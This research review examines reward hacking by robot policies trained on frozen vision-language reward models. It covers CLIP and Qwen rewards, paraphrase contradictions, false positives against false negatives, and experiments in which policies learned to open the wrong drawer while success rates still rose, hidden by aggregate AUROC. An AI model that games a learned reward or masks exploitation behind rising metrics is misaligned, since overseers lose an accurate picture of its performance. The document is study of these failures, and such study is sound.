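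Earlier work had given a more hopeful picture. It mostly used CLIP, a family of paired image and text encoders that supply a similarity reward. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, trained policies from scratch on frozen CLIP models. Their agents found, lifted and moved objects in a simulated house, or opened apps on an emulated Android phone. The reward depended on how well the current image $o$ matched the instruction $c$ compared with other instructions $c'$ from the same environment:

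$$P(c \mid o) = \frac{\exp(u(o)\cdot v(c)/T)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(u(o)\cdot v(c')/T)}.$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the image and text encoders, and $T$ controls how sharply the comparison favours the best match. The reward was 1 when $P$ exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. Comparing instructions gives some protection against wrong-object failures. If the agent lifts a plate when told to lift a mug, and "lift a plate" is among the other instructions, that instruction should get most of the probability. The episode also ended at the first reward, so the policy couldn't collect reward repeatedly from the same false positive, as it could in Assemble-Nut.

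Baumli and colleagues plotted the learned and true rewards over training. Both rose, with a systematic gap between them. They saw no reward hacking "within the training budget", though they don't give the number of steps in the text. By reward hacking they meant overoptimization, so the policy may still have exploited the learned reward. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the true reward comes from held-out tasks and the learned reward from the training tasks.

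Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, optimized harder and reported the amount of training. They trained a simulated humanoid to take up poses from short descriptions such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", using the similarity score as the reward at every step. Each policy trained for 10 million steps, or about 100,000 episodes of 100 steps, with roughly one update per step.

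With the largest public CLIP model, five of the eight poses reached 100% success: kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raised arms and the splits. Hands on hips reached 64%, while crossed arms and standing on one leg had 0%. With three smaller CLIP models, kneeling had a 0% success rate. Rocamonde and colleagues concluded that these rewards are "remarkably robust as long as the VLM is large enough".

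The kneeling result deserves some weight because the researchers evaluated the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward. If the policy had found another pose that earned more, this selection would have favoured it. But the humanoid poses had no programmed check of success, so one of the researchers watched 100 rollouts per policy and counted a rollout as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of the episode. Nobody measured how often failures earned high reward before and after training, so the zero success rates for the smaller models could mean that the policies exploited the reward or that the reward was too weak to learn from.

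Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms, one of the failed poses, from ordinary standing. If they are right, standing would earn nearly full reward, and the policy would gain little from crossing its arms. They left robustness to optimization pressure for future work.

Training against a fixed reward model also worked in a more recent, shorter run. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B to estimate task progress from video frames, froze it, and used it to improve a robot policy that had already learned from demonstrations. After 30 rounds of training, or about 768,000 steps, success on simulated manipulation tasks rose from 55.6% to 58.9%, compared with 60.7% for a policy trained on the simulator's reward. They trained only one policy per condition, so the 3.3-point gain could partly be luck.

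Wu and colleagues also checked whether the fixed reward became less accurate on the trained policy's behaviour, which few others have done. They measured how reliably it ranked states above ones that were worse according to the simulator, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.874 on the initial policy's rollouts and 0.950 on the trained policy's. If the policy had been moving towards the reward model's errors, the score would probably have fallen. They attribute the rise to the trained policy reaching successful states more often. An overall ranking score can still miss one kind of failure that became more common, but nothing in this run resembles Assemble-Nut.

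### Are larger reward models exploited less?

In the CLIP experiments, larger models gave better rewards. Baumli and colleagues found that going from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters improved both the accuracy of the reward on recorded behaviour and the true performance of the policies trained on it. Rocamonde and colleagues measured the distance between reward and human labels with

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

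where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. The distance fell smoothly with model size, but success at kneeling jumped from 0% to 100% between the two largest models. Average accuracy therefore gave little warning of when training would work. The labelled images also all came from policies trained with the largest model. A smaller model's worst errors may lie in poses that only its own policy would have reached, and this test would miss them.

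Even in that experiment, model size alone wasn't enough. With the largest model and the simulator's original graphics and camera, kneeling succeeded 36% of the time. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle then raised it to 100%.

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) give less reason to rely on size. In *SOLE-R1*, they trained robot policies from random starting behaviour on 40 tasks with different fixed reward models. With GPT-5 or Gemini-3-Pro as the reward model, policies quickly found behaviour that earned high predicted reward without true success. Their own 8-billion-parameter model, SOLE-R1, was harder to exploit. Policies trained with it succeeded on 24 tasks, compared with fewer than ten for each of the other reward models. They had fine-tuned SOLE-R1 on robot videos that included random deviations and reversed footage, in which the robot appears to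 undo its progress. A smaller specialised model can therefore beat much larger general ones, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size because the models were also trained differently.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* makes a cleaner comparison, replacing Qwen3-VL-8B with the 32-billion-parameter version on two MetaWorld tasks. Policy success did not improve substantially and in some cases got worse. A large model trained on robot data can still make simple errors. Lee and colleagues show that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left a drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it.

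*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found less hacking in larger models, across a range of 2 to 32 billion parameters, although even the larger models still did some. But the model that varied in size appears to be the policy, which answers questions about images, so the result provides little evidence about whether a larger reward model is safer.

### The same behaviour under different wordings

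A fixed reward model always gives the same score to the same video and instruction, but paraphrasing the instruction can change that score from success to failure. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested this on 2,390 recordings of real robots with 21,673 paraphrases. In one example, "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl" received opposite scores for the same video. They count a recording as contradictory if at least one paraphrase scores 1 or 2 out of 5 (failure) and at least one other scores 4 or 5 (success).

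The table shows the share of contradictory recordings when the paraphrases turned a description of the action into a description of the end result, or the reverse. Lee and colleagues trained the RoboReward model family on scored robot videos.

| Model family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 | 12B: 20.7% | | 27B: 32.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 8B: 25.7% | 32B: 19.3% | 235B: 25.7% |
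| RoboReward | 4B: 8.6% | | 8B: 11.4% |

Larger models are not consistently better, but training on scored robot behaviour seems to help a lot. The worst model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, contradicted itself on 60.7% of recordings.

Jeung and colleagues used these scores to choose the best of 20 recordings for each task, though they didn't train a policy on them. Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same average error, 0.97 points. Flash-Lite's choices had an average true score of 3.22, barely above the 3.16 of a random choice. Claude's choices averaged 3.98, and only 16.4% of them were contradictory. So two reward models with the same average error can lead to very different results when something selects for their highest scores.

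A policy trained under one wording isn't exposed to the contradictory rewards that other wordings would produce. If the reward model gives a failed attempt a 5 under that wording, training consistently reinforces the attempt, even if most paraphrases would have led to a 1. The policy can then exploit an error specific to the wording. An easy check is to score the trained policy's rollouts under paraphrases that weren't used in training. A sharp drop in reward suggests this kind of exploitation. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence against exploitation, because the reward model could misread the image under every wording, for example by missing the gap between nut and peg.

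Averaging the scores over several paraphrases reduced contradictions and error, but it required more queries and didn't remove the contradictions entirely. Jeung and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-4B with a penalty on the variance of its scores across paraphrases, which cut its contradictory recordings from 20.0% to 5.7%. Much of that gain may come from training on labelled robot videos rather than from the penalty, since the RoboReward model of the same size reached 8.6% without it.

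### Which runs broke and which held up

| Task | Fixed reward model | Training | Measure of true success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble-Nut | Qwen3-VL-8B | 100-step episodes, reward at every step | simulator | reward rose, no success |
| Lid on pot | Qwen3-VL-8B | about 100 episodes of up to 30 steps | gripper position | frequent false positives, weaker policy |
| House and phone tasks | CLIP, up to 1.4B | one reward per episode | simulator | both rewards rose |
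| Kneeling | largest CLIP | 10 million steps | one person's judgement | 100% success |
| Kneeling | three smaller CLIP models | 10 million steps | one person's judgement | 0% success |
| Manipulation in simulation | fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B | 768,000 steps | simulator | 55.6% to 58.9% success |

Training length doesn't account for the difference between these runs. The kneeling policy still performed well after 10 million steps, while the policy on the real arm did poorly within about 3,000. Even a single round of selection can do harm. Wu and colleagues scored 60 real attempts at opening a drawer with Qwen3-VL-8B before fine-tuning, then trained the policy to imitate the attempts that scored well. Success fell from 28 to 11 out of 60. More training gives a policy more chances to find a rare error in the reward model, but it needs very few chances when errors are common.

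The task seems to matter more than model size. A single image of the whole body shows whether a humanoid is kneeling, and a partly kneeling humanoid looks different from a fully kneeling one. In Assemble-Nut, success depends on a small gap between two objects, and the robot passes through many states that look almost finished. With a fixed reward, success must earn more than anything else the policy can reach. The largest CLIP model apparently met this condition for kneeling, but Qwen3-VL-8B didn't for Assemble-Nut. Model size helps when it changes whether success earns the most reward, which may be why it made such a difference with CLIP and so little with Qwen.

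None of these experiments varied the task, the model and the length of training separately, so the effect of each is uncertain. The successful runs also had weaker tests for exploitation than Assemble-Nut did. The kneeling experiment did not record true success during training, and Baumli and colleagues checked whether true reward fell. Neither approach would have revealed a policy that succeeded more often while also earning more reward from its failures.

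## Is it worse to reward failures or to miss successes?

The vision-language model in the Assemble-Nut experiment rewarded some unfinished attempts and missed nearly all the successes. Anyone repairing such a model needs to know which error is worse, because a stricter threshold removes false positives but adds false negatives. Demo2Reward's objective assumes that rewarding failures is worse, and gives a hundred times as much weight to refusing failures as to rewarding successes.

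Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that false-positive rewards do more harm than false negatives, which they say are commonly assumed to be the main problem. The first version of their paper cited Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, as blaming an 11% false-negative rate for failed training.

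### What Du and colleagues reported

Du's method, Exploring with LLMs (ELLM), uses a language model to suggest goals such as chopping a tree. A captioner then describes what the agent just did, and the agent receives a reward if the caption is similar enough to a suggested goal. In most of the experiments, the captions came from the simulator and were correct. For one test in Crafter, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft, Du and colleagues trained a captioner on about 1,750 labels so that it would make mistakes.

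Their account of those mistakes is the opposite of the one attributed to them. The learned captioner had a low false-negative rate and a false-positive rate they call "rather high". Training didn't fail either, since performance dropped over three runs but stayed relatively good.

This doesn't show that false positives are harmless, because the setup limited the damage they could do. The agent could earn each goal's reward only once per episode, and the captioner described only transitions in which the agent's action had succeeded.

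Du and colleagues do worry about missed successes elsewhere in the paper. In Crafter, the language model never suggested making a wood pickaxe, so the agent couldn't earn a reward for making one. They warn that this kind of omission can permanently prevent an agent from learning a key skill.

Their experiment in Housekeep, a simulator in which a robot tidies rooms, supports the same conclusion. The language model judged whether each object belonged in each place. It accepted 85.7% and 87.5% of the correct placements in two rooms, but only 50% and 66.7% in the other two. In all four rooms, it rejected between 87% and 94% of the wrong placements. The robot did much better in the first two rooms, and since the rejection rates hardly differed, missed successes are a more likely explanation than rewarded failures. However, the experiment covered only four rooms, and they also held different objects.

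### High scores for failed instructions

Huang and colleagues used three games in which the true reward is rare. For Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari platform game, they wrote 97 instructions, such as "climb down the middle ladder". In Minigrid, the agent must touch objects in the right order across nine rooms. In Crafter, a fixed list of instructions leads up to mining a diamond.

They fine-tuned CLIP on expert recordings paired with matching instructions, using about 80,000 pairs each for Minigrid and Crafter and 300 for Montezuma. They used the fine-tuned model to build two similarity rewards. Pixl2R compares the latest frame with the instruction, while ELLM-, a variant of Du's reward, compares a short sequence of frames with it.

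The researchers tested these models by altering matching pairs of recordings and instructions and checking whether the similarity score fell. They reversed the recording, put "do not" in front of the instruction, or joined two tasks and swapped the order of the recordings. They also cut off half of a joined recording or half of a joined instruction. The altered pairs still received high scores. According to one version of the paper, the fine-tuning data had included similar altered pairs as hard negatives.

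Huang and colleagues attribute these errors to two weaknesses of similarity scores. Shared words can outweigh a difference in outcome, as with "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill". The scores also change little when steps are missing or out of order, so an agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may earn its reward just by picking up the tool.

However, some of the altered pairs aren't failures. If an agent grabs a key and then jumps to a roof, it has still carried out the instruction to grab the key, so cutting the second instruction leaves a correct pair. Cutting the second recording is a better test, because the agent has then left half the task undone.

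The errors also appeared during training. In Montezuma, agents commonly earned reward for falling off cliffs. Tests on recorded examples had revealed little of this kind of problem. On Crafter's test pairs, about 98% of the recordings that the models accepted were correct, yet agents trained on these rewards did badly. The models also missed successes in Minigrid, where agents often reached a goal state that the reward model didn't recognise.

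### Worse than having no learned reward

Each agent trained for a million frames with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Huang and colleagues scored it by the geometric mean of its success rates on the subtasks. They compared the results with those of agents trained with DEIR, a bonus for reaching new observations that does not depend on the instructions. Averaged over the three games, agents trained with Pixl2R scored 49% lower than the DEIR agents, and agents trained with ELLM- scored 41% lower.

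This comparison alone is weak evidence about false positives, because a useless reward would also lose to a good exploration bonus. Plain PPO, which had neither kind of extra reward, is a more informative baseline, and it scored only 28% below DEIR. A reward model that never rewarded anything would have left plain PPO unchanged, so missing every success could not have made the agents score lower than plain PPO. Some of the harm therefore came from rewards the models did give.

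Those rewards may not all have been false positives. In Crafter, Huang and colleagues found that the fixed list of instructions itself hindered the agent, partly because the list had no instruction for dealing with zombies. In Montezuma, ELLM- performed almost the same as plain PPO. The clearest evidence comes from Minigrid, where plain PPO scored 25.0, ELLM- 19.4 and Pixl2R 12.4.

### Adding each error on purpose

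Huang and colleagues compared the two errors directly by replacing the learned reward with one programmed from the true subgoals, then adding each error separately. One variant withheld the reward in a certain percentage of the rewarded states. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-off reward of 0.1 at irrelevant locations covering the same percentage of the map. The agent's score fell further with these false positives than with the missed rewards.

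The same percentage doesn't produce the same amount of error in both variants, though. Suppose a map has 1,000 locations and 10 subgoals that each give a reward of 1. At 20%, the first variant removes two rewards, worth 2 in total. The second adds 200 false rewards, worth 20 in total, twice as much as all the true rewards. A fairer test would match the variants on the total reward removed or added, or on how much of it the initial policy is likely to encounter.

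A second experiment partly avoids this problem because it includes the largest possible false-negative error, a reward model that never gives a reward. Agents had to cross three rooms of Montezuma and leave by a particular door. Some agents also received RND, another novelty bonus. Learning speed is the area under the curve of total reward over training, averaged over five runs.

| Instruction reward | Novelty bonus | Learning speed | Success rate |
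|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | all failed | 0% |
| correct | no | 0.287 | 100% |
| none | yes | 0.550 | 100% |
| correct | yes | 0.608 | 100% |
| correct, plus small rewards near each target | yes | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| paid in any order | yes | 0.051 | 16.7% |

With the novelty bonus, removing every instruction reward lowered learning speed by 0.058, which is less than the variation between runs. The two kinds of false positive lowered it by 0.425 and 0.557. When the reward ignored the order of the instructions, the agent fixated on the last one, "walk left to the door", without first fetching the key.

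But the top two rows show that without the novelty bonus, removing the instruction rewards cut the success rate from 100% to zero. Missed successes did little harm in this experiment only because the novelty bonus gave the agent another reason to explore. The experiment didn't include false positives without the bonus, so it doesn't show which error is worse for an agent that depends entirely on the learned reward.

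### What the theorem proves

Huang and colleagues also offer a five-step theoretical argument, which builds on a framework called Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning (Cheng and colleagues, 2021).

1. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most true reward that any policy can still expect from state $s$, with later rewards discounted. If only the goal pays, and it pays 1, then $V^*(s)=\gamma^n$ for a goal $n$ steps away, where $\gamma$ is the discount per step.
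2. Treat the learned reward as an estimate $h(s)$ of this value. Rewarding a failure makes the goal look closer than it is. With $\gamma=0.95$, a goal 20 steps away is worth 0.36. If the reward model wrongly counts a 10-step subtask as done, the estimate rises to 0.60.
3. Compare the trained policy $\pi$ with the best possible one. The value it loses is $V^*(s_0)-V^\pi(s_0)=\text{regret}+\text{bias}$. The regret measures how far the policy falls short on the reward it trained on, and the bias comes from errors in $h$.
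4. The bias has an upper bound, $(1-\beta)\gamma(A+B)$, where $\beta$ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when training relies less on $h$. The two terms are

$$A=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\sum_{t\ge1}(\beta\gamma)^{t-1}(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t))\right], \qquad B=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t))\right].$$

$A$ is the sum of the underestimates along the best policy's path. $B$ is the sum of the overestimates along the trained policy's path, measured against $\tilde V^*$, the best value obtainable in the problem with the learned reward added. The estimate $h$ is pessimistic if looking one step ahead never lowers it, that is, if $\max_a\left(r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')]\right)\ge h(s)$ in every state. $B$ is then at most zero, and $A$ alone limits the bias. An overestimate breaks this condition, and $B$ can then grow because the policy may learn to visit more states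 with overestimated values.

The last step describes a plausible feedback loop, but a looser upper bound doesn't mean the policy loses more. In this setting, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so no policy can lose more than 1, however large the bound becomes. Missed successes also loosen the bound, since they lower $h$ and so increase $A$.

The condition is also stricter than never overestimating a state's value, which is how Huang and colleagues explain it. Suppose a state two steps from the goal has a true value of 0.90, and the model estimates 0.5. The model misses the only next state, one step from the goal, and estimates its value as 0. Looking one step ahead from the first state gives $0.95\times0=0$, so the estimate of 0.5 is not pessimistic, even though the model underestimated both states. A reward model that misses only some successes may therefore not be pessimistic, although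 one that misses all of them is.

An earlier version of the paper makes a simpler argument, which divides policies into those that succeed and those that earn reward by failing. The push towards success then depends on the difference between the two groups' average rewards. False positives and false negatives both reduce this difference. Huang and colleagues claim that false negatives preserve it, but an unrewarded success lowers the average for successful policies. The two errors differ in another part of the formula, where rewarded failures also add a pull in the wrong direction.

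### BiMI, a stricter reward

The original versions of Pixl2R and ELLM- reward the agent at every step. Once the rewards for an instruction total 2.0, the agent moves on to the next one. An agent can therefore move on without carrying out an instruction by spending four steps at a similarity of 0.5.

Huang and colleagues propose a replacement called BiMI, short for Binary Mutual Information. For a rollout so far $\tau$ and an instruction $l$, it pays

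$$r(\tau,l)=\max\left(\left[p(l\mid\tau)\ge\hat q\right]-p(l),\,0\right).$$

Here $p(l\mid\tau)$ is the similarity score, $\hat q$ is a threshold, and the bracket is 1 or 0, as in AGILE's reward. The agent receives the reward only once, then moves to the next instruction. The term $p(l)$ is the share of steps in the previous policy's rollouts at which the score reached the threshold, so an instruction gives a smaller reward if its score reached the threshold often.

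Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the instruction to climb down a ladder fired at 5% of steps in the last round. A correct climb that scores 0.86 receives a reward of $1-0.05=0.95$. Walking beside the ladder scores 0.60 and receives nothing, whereas the old reward would have been positive at every step. But a fall that scores 0.82 also receives 0.95. If the policy learns to fall and the firing rate rises to 40%, the reward for a fall drops to $1-0.40=0.60$, but so does the reward for a correct climb. The frequency term therefore makes the instruction less rewarding overall, but it doesn't distinguish correct climbs from falls.

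The threshold comes from the scores of successful examples and is meant to accept at least 90% of them. The published algorithm sets it at the 90th percentile, which only about a tenth of successes reach. The 10th percentile would fit the stated aim. The fine-tuned models recognised 95–98% of successes in testing, so the experiments probably used a lower threshold than the published one.

The table gives the scores in the three games. "Binary" is the one-off reward without the frequency term, and "novelty" is DEIR.

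| Extra reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (plain PPO) | 0.151 | 25.0 | 16.9 |
| novelty | 0.174 | 55.6 | 19.8 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R, binary | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI and novelty | 0.267 | 57.8 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM-, binary | 0.151 | 29.8 | 11.2 |
| ELLM-, BiMI | 0.156 | 33.7 | 9.4 |
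| ELLM-, BiMI and novelty | 0.279 | 56.3 | 13.2 |

Huang and colleagues report average improvements of 67% for Pixl2R and 22% for ELLM-, mostly from Minigrid. BiMI recovered much of the lost performance there, but adding it to the novelty bonus made little difference. The combination clearly beat the bonus alone only in Montezuma.

In Crafter, every agent with an instruction reward did worse than plain PPO. The binary reward helped slightly, but the frequency term more than cancelled the gain. Survival in Crafter depends on repeating subtasks such as drinking water, and BiMI reduces the reward for an instruction the more often that reward fires. Frequent reward can come from necessary behavior as well as from exploitation.

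These results fit the view that false positives caused much of the harm, but they don't isolate the cause. BiMI makes rewards harder to earn, stops repeated rewards and changes when the agent moves to the next instruction. Any of these changes could have produced the gain in Minigrid.

### When each error does more harm

Under a fixed reward, a single failure that is rewarded too highly can score higher than success. A missed success matters less if the policy can succeed in another way that the model does reward. This is a general reason to expect false positives to do more harm, at least when there are many ways to fail and several ways to succeed.

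Missing successes loses its advantage over rewarding failures when there is only one way to succeed. An agent that never earns reward for making a pickaxe can't earn it by making the pickaxe differently. Missed successes probably also hurt performance in the Stick-Pull task.

The harm from a false positive also depends on where it leads. A false positive can help only if the task takes fewer steps to finish from the rewarded state. An agent that earns reward for approaching the right block ends up closer to moving it, which may be how AGILE's early false positives helped its policy, if they helped at all. An agent that earns reward for falling off a cliff can't finish the task, because the fall ends the attempt. In Montezuma, small rewards near each target slowed learning and agents often visited dead ends, which shows that being close to the target on the screen isn't enough.

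A small false reward can outweigh the reward for success if the agent can collect it repeatedly. With a discount of 0.95, a reward of 1 for succeeding 20 steps from now is worth 0.36 today. A false reward of 0.1 that the agent can collect only once is worth less than that. If the agent can collect it at every step of a 100-step episode, it is worth about 2.0, and the best policy for the learned reward is to keep failing. Even a one-off false reward can delay learning, because a policy that has never succeeded has not yet been trained on the larger reward for success.

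Later correction limits the damage from both errors. In Cheng's framework, for example, training can raise $\beta$ to 1, gradually removing the learned reward's influence. But when the correction depends on examples from the policy's own rollouts, false negatives may be harder to fix. The policy learns to repeat rewarded failures, so they are likely to appear in a sample of rollouts, while unrewarded successes may become rarer, leaving few examples that could reveal the mistake.

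## Can a policy exploit the reward while its success rate rises?

A policy can learn to repeat rewarded failures without losing any successes. While most of its attempts are still unrewarded failures, training can turn some of them into successes and others into rewarded failures, so both become more common. Someone who watches only the average reward and the success rate will see both rise, with no sign of the exploitation.

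Luo and colleagues designed the experiments in CriticHack, an October 2026 preprint, to detect this. They trained robot policies on fixed learned rewards and used the simulator's record to count successes and wrong-object failures separately. Their main reward model was Robometer, which Liang and colleagues had used earlier to raise success on one real-robot task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward.

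### The drawer experiment

The robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm, and the upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt is a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer opens less than 54 mm and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further. The remaining failures count as "other failures", and in most of them the robot achieves little.

The robot runs a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it in several steps into a short sequence of movements. The policy had learned from demonstrations and had never trained on a learned reward. In 512 test rollouts, it opened the middle drawer 88 times (17.2%) and had 72 wrong-object failures (14.1%). The other 352 rollouts failed in other ways.

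Each training run used 5,040 rollouts. In five runs, Robometer received eight video frames and the instruction "open the middle drawer" after each rollout, and the reward was its estimated probability of success at the last frame. Luo and colleagues trained five more policies from the same starting point on the simulator's completion signal, which measures how far the middle drawer has opened as a fraction of 54 mm, capped at 1. They tested all ten policies on the same 512 random seeds as the initial policy. The table gives the average changes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

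| Change after training | Trained on Robometer | Trained on completion |
|---|---|---|
| Success, in percentage points | +10.2 (6.9 to 13.6) | +13.9 (9.5 to 18.3) |
| Wrong-object failures, in percentage points | +10.9 (7.3 to 14.4) | +1.6 (−1.9 to 5.2) |
| Average Robometer score | +0.137 | +0.062 |

This meets the test for exploitation set out at the start. Wrong-object failures scored an average of 0.61, almost as high as the 0.64 for successes, and they became more common. A general tendency to open more drawers can't explain the increase, because the policies trained on completion learned to open the middle drawer but didn't open the upper one much more often. Both groups of policies also ended at about the same KL divergence from the initial policy.

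The result was consistent across runs and didn't depend on the 20 mm threshold. Wrong-object failures rose in all five Robometer runs, by 9.2 to 13.5 points, and three more runs per reward on a second machine gave similar results. The difference between the two rewards remained at every threshold from 5 to 50 mm.

Even the rise in success overstated the improvement. Success rose by 10.0 points over all eight Robometer runs, but about half of that gain came from rollouts in which the robot opened the middle drawer and also pulled the upper one more than 20 mm further. Successes that left the upper drawer alone rose by only 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 under the completion signal.

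A second set of runs used a different cabinet layout and started from a policy that had already trained on learned rewards. Success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. Luo and colleagues compared the outcome on each seed before and after training, which gave 2,560 pairs over five runs. In 302 pairs, another kind of failure became a success, and in 189 it became a wrong-object failure. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, while 50 pairs changed the other way. The growth in wrong-object failures therefore came mostly from attempts that had previously achieved little, so it didn't lower the success rate.

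### Other rewards and a physical robot

RoboReward-8B has the same problem as Robometer, even though it had the lowest error of all the models on Lee and colleagues' own benchmark. When Luo and colleagues trained three policies on it, success rose by 5.9 points and wrong-object failures rose by 11.6 points.

They also tested the reward scheme that Liang and colleagues use with Robometer in practice. The robot loses a little reward at each step, depending on its estimated progress, until Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6. Under this scheme, the success rate rose by 5.7 points and the rate of wrong-object failures rose by 11.1. In a separate set of drawer rollouts, the success probability passed the threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. It also passed earlier, on average, in the wrong-object failures, so the robot could lose less reward by opening the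 wrong drawer than by opening the right one.

For a physical test, Luo and colleagues built a full-size copy of the simulated cabinet and ran the policies on a Franka Research 3 arm without further training. In each of 120 rounds, the arm ran the initial policy, a policy trained on Robometer and a policy trained on completion, in random order. The trained policies came from three training runs per reward.

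| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The difference in wrong-object failures between the two trained groups is 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. Luo and colleagues chose this comparison before the first trial, which makes the result more convincing. The rise in success after training on Robometer is less certain because its interval includes zero. The robot trials confirm that the learned habit persists outside the simulator, but the evidence that success also rises comes mainly from simulation.

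### How overall accuracy hides the error

Researchers often summarise a reward model's accuracy with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On the initial policy's 512 drawer rollouts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850.

That figure averages over two very different comparisons. Against other failures, successes had an AUROC of 0.914. Against wrong-object failures, it was only 0.539. Of the 424 failures, 352 belonged to the easy group and 72 to the hard one, so the overall value is

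$$\frac{352}{424}\times 0.914+\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539 = 0.850.$$

Wrong-object failures make up only 17% of all failures, so they have little influence on the overall AUROC. Even if Robometer had scored every one of them above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. A reward model can therefore score well on a benchmark with many clumsy failures and few plausible ones while giving higher rewards for the wrong drawer than for the right one.

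Something close to this happened with the policy that had already trained on learned rewards. Over 20,992 rollouts from different stages of its further training, Robometer's AUROC was 0.813 overall but 0.372 against wrong-object failures. Robometer usually scored the wrong drawer higher than the right one, and 13 of the 16 rollouts it scored highest were wrong-object failures.

To find out why, Luo and colleagues rescored stored drawer videos under different instructions. With "pick up the cup", scores fell almost to zero, so Robometer responds to the kind of task. But with "open the top drawer", videos of the robot opening the middle drawer scored 0.75 on average, while videos of it opening the top drawer without completing the original task scored 0.60. Changing the named drawer widened the gap in favour of the middle drawer, when it should have reversed the order of the scores. RoboReward-8B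 made the same kind of mistake.

### Which outcomes become more common

Wrong-object failures increased in the main experiment even though they scored slightly below successes. Training favours behaviour that scores well relative to the policy's other attempts, and most of those scored far lower than wrong-object failures. A standard result about KL penalties makes this precise.

Suppose training seeks the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

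$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $r$ is the learned reward, $\pi_0$ the initial policy and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to its start, so it corresponds to weak optimization. Now define a new policy by reweighting the initial policy's rollouts:

$$\pi^*(\tau)=\frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(\tau)=\beta\log Z+\beta\log\left(\pi^*(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau)\right)$, and substituting this into the objective turns it into

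$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes this reweighting as updating a prior belief, with the reward as the evidence.

Luo and colleagues apply the formula to classes of outcome. If a class $c$ starts with share $p_0(c)$ of all rollouts, its share after training is

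$$p_\beta(c)=p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid c\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}.$$

When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$, and so

$$p_\beta(c)\approx p_0(c)\left(1+\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]}{\beta}\right).$$

Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average reward across all the initial policy's rollouts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives the same condition for language models that learn to agree with their users.

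On the drawer task, the average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all rollouts. Both outcomes score well above the overall average, so the rule predicts that both will become more common, even though successes score higher than wrong-object failures.

We can also roughly estimate the size of the changes. The three averages imply that other failures scored about 0.18. We assume that every rollout in a class earned exactly its class average and set $\beta=0.5$, which makes other failures fall by about as much as they did in the experiment.

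| Outcome | Initial share | Average score | Weight $e^{r/\beta}$ | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 29.7% | 27.4% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 22.9% | 25.0% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47.4% | 47.6% |

Each predicted share is the initial share multiplied by its weight, then divided by the total of these products. The predicted gains are 12.5 points for success and 8.8 for wrong-object failures, and the measured gains are 10.2 and 10.9.

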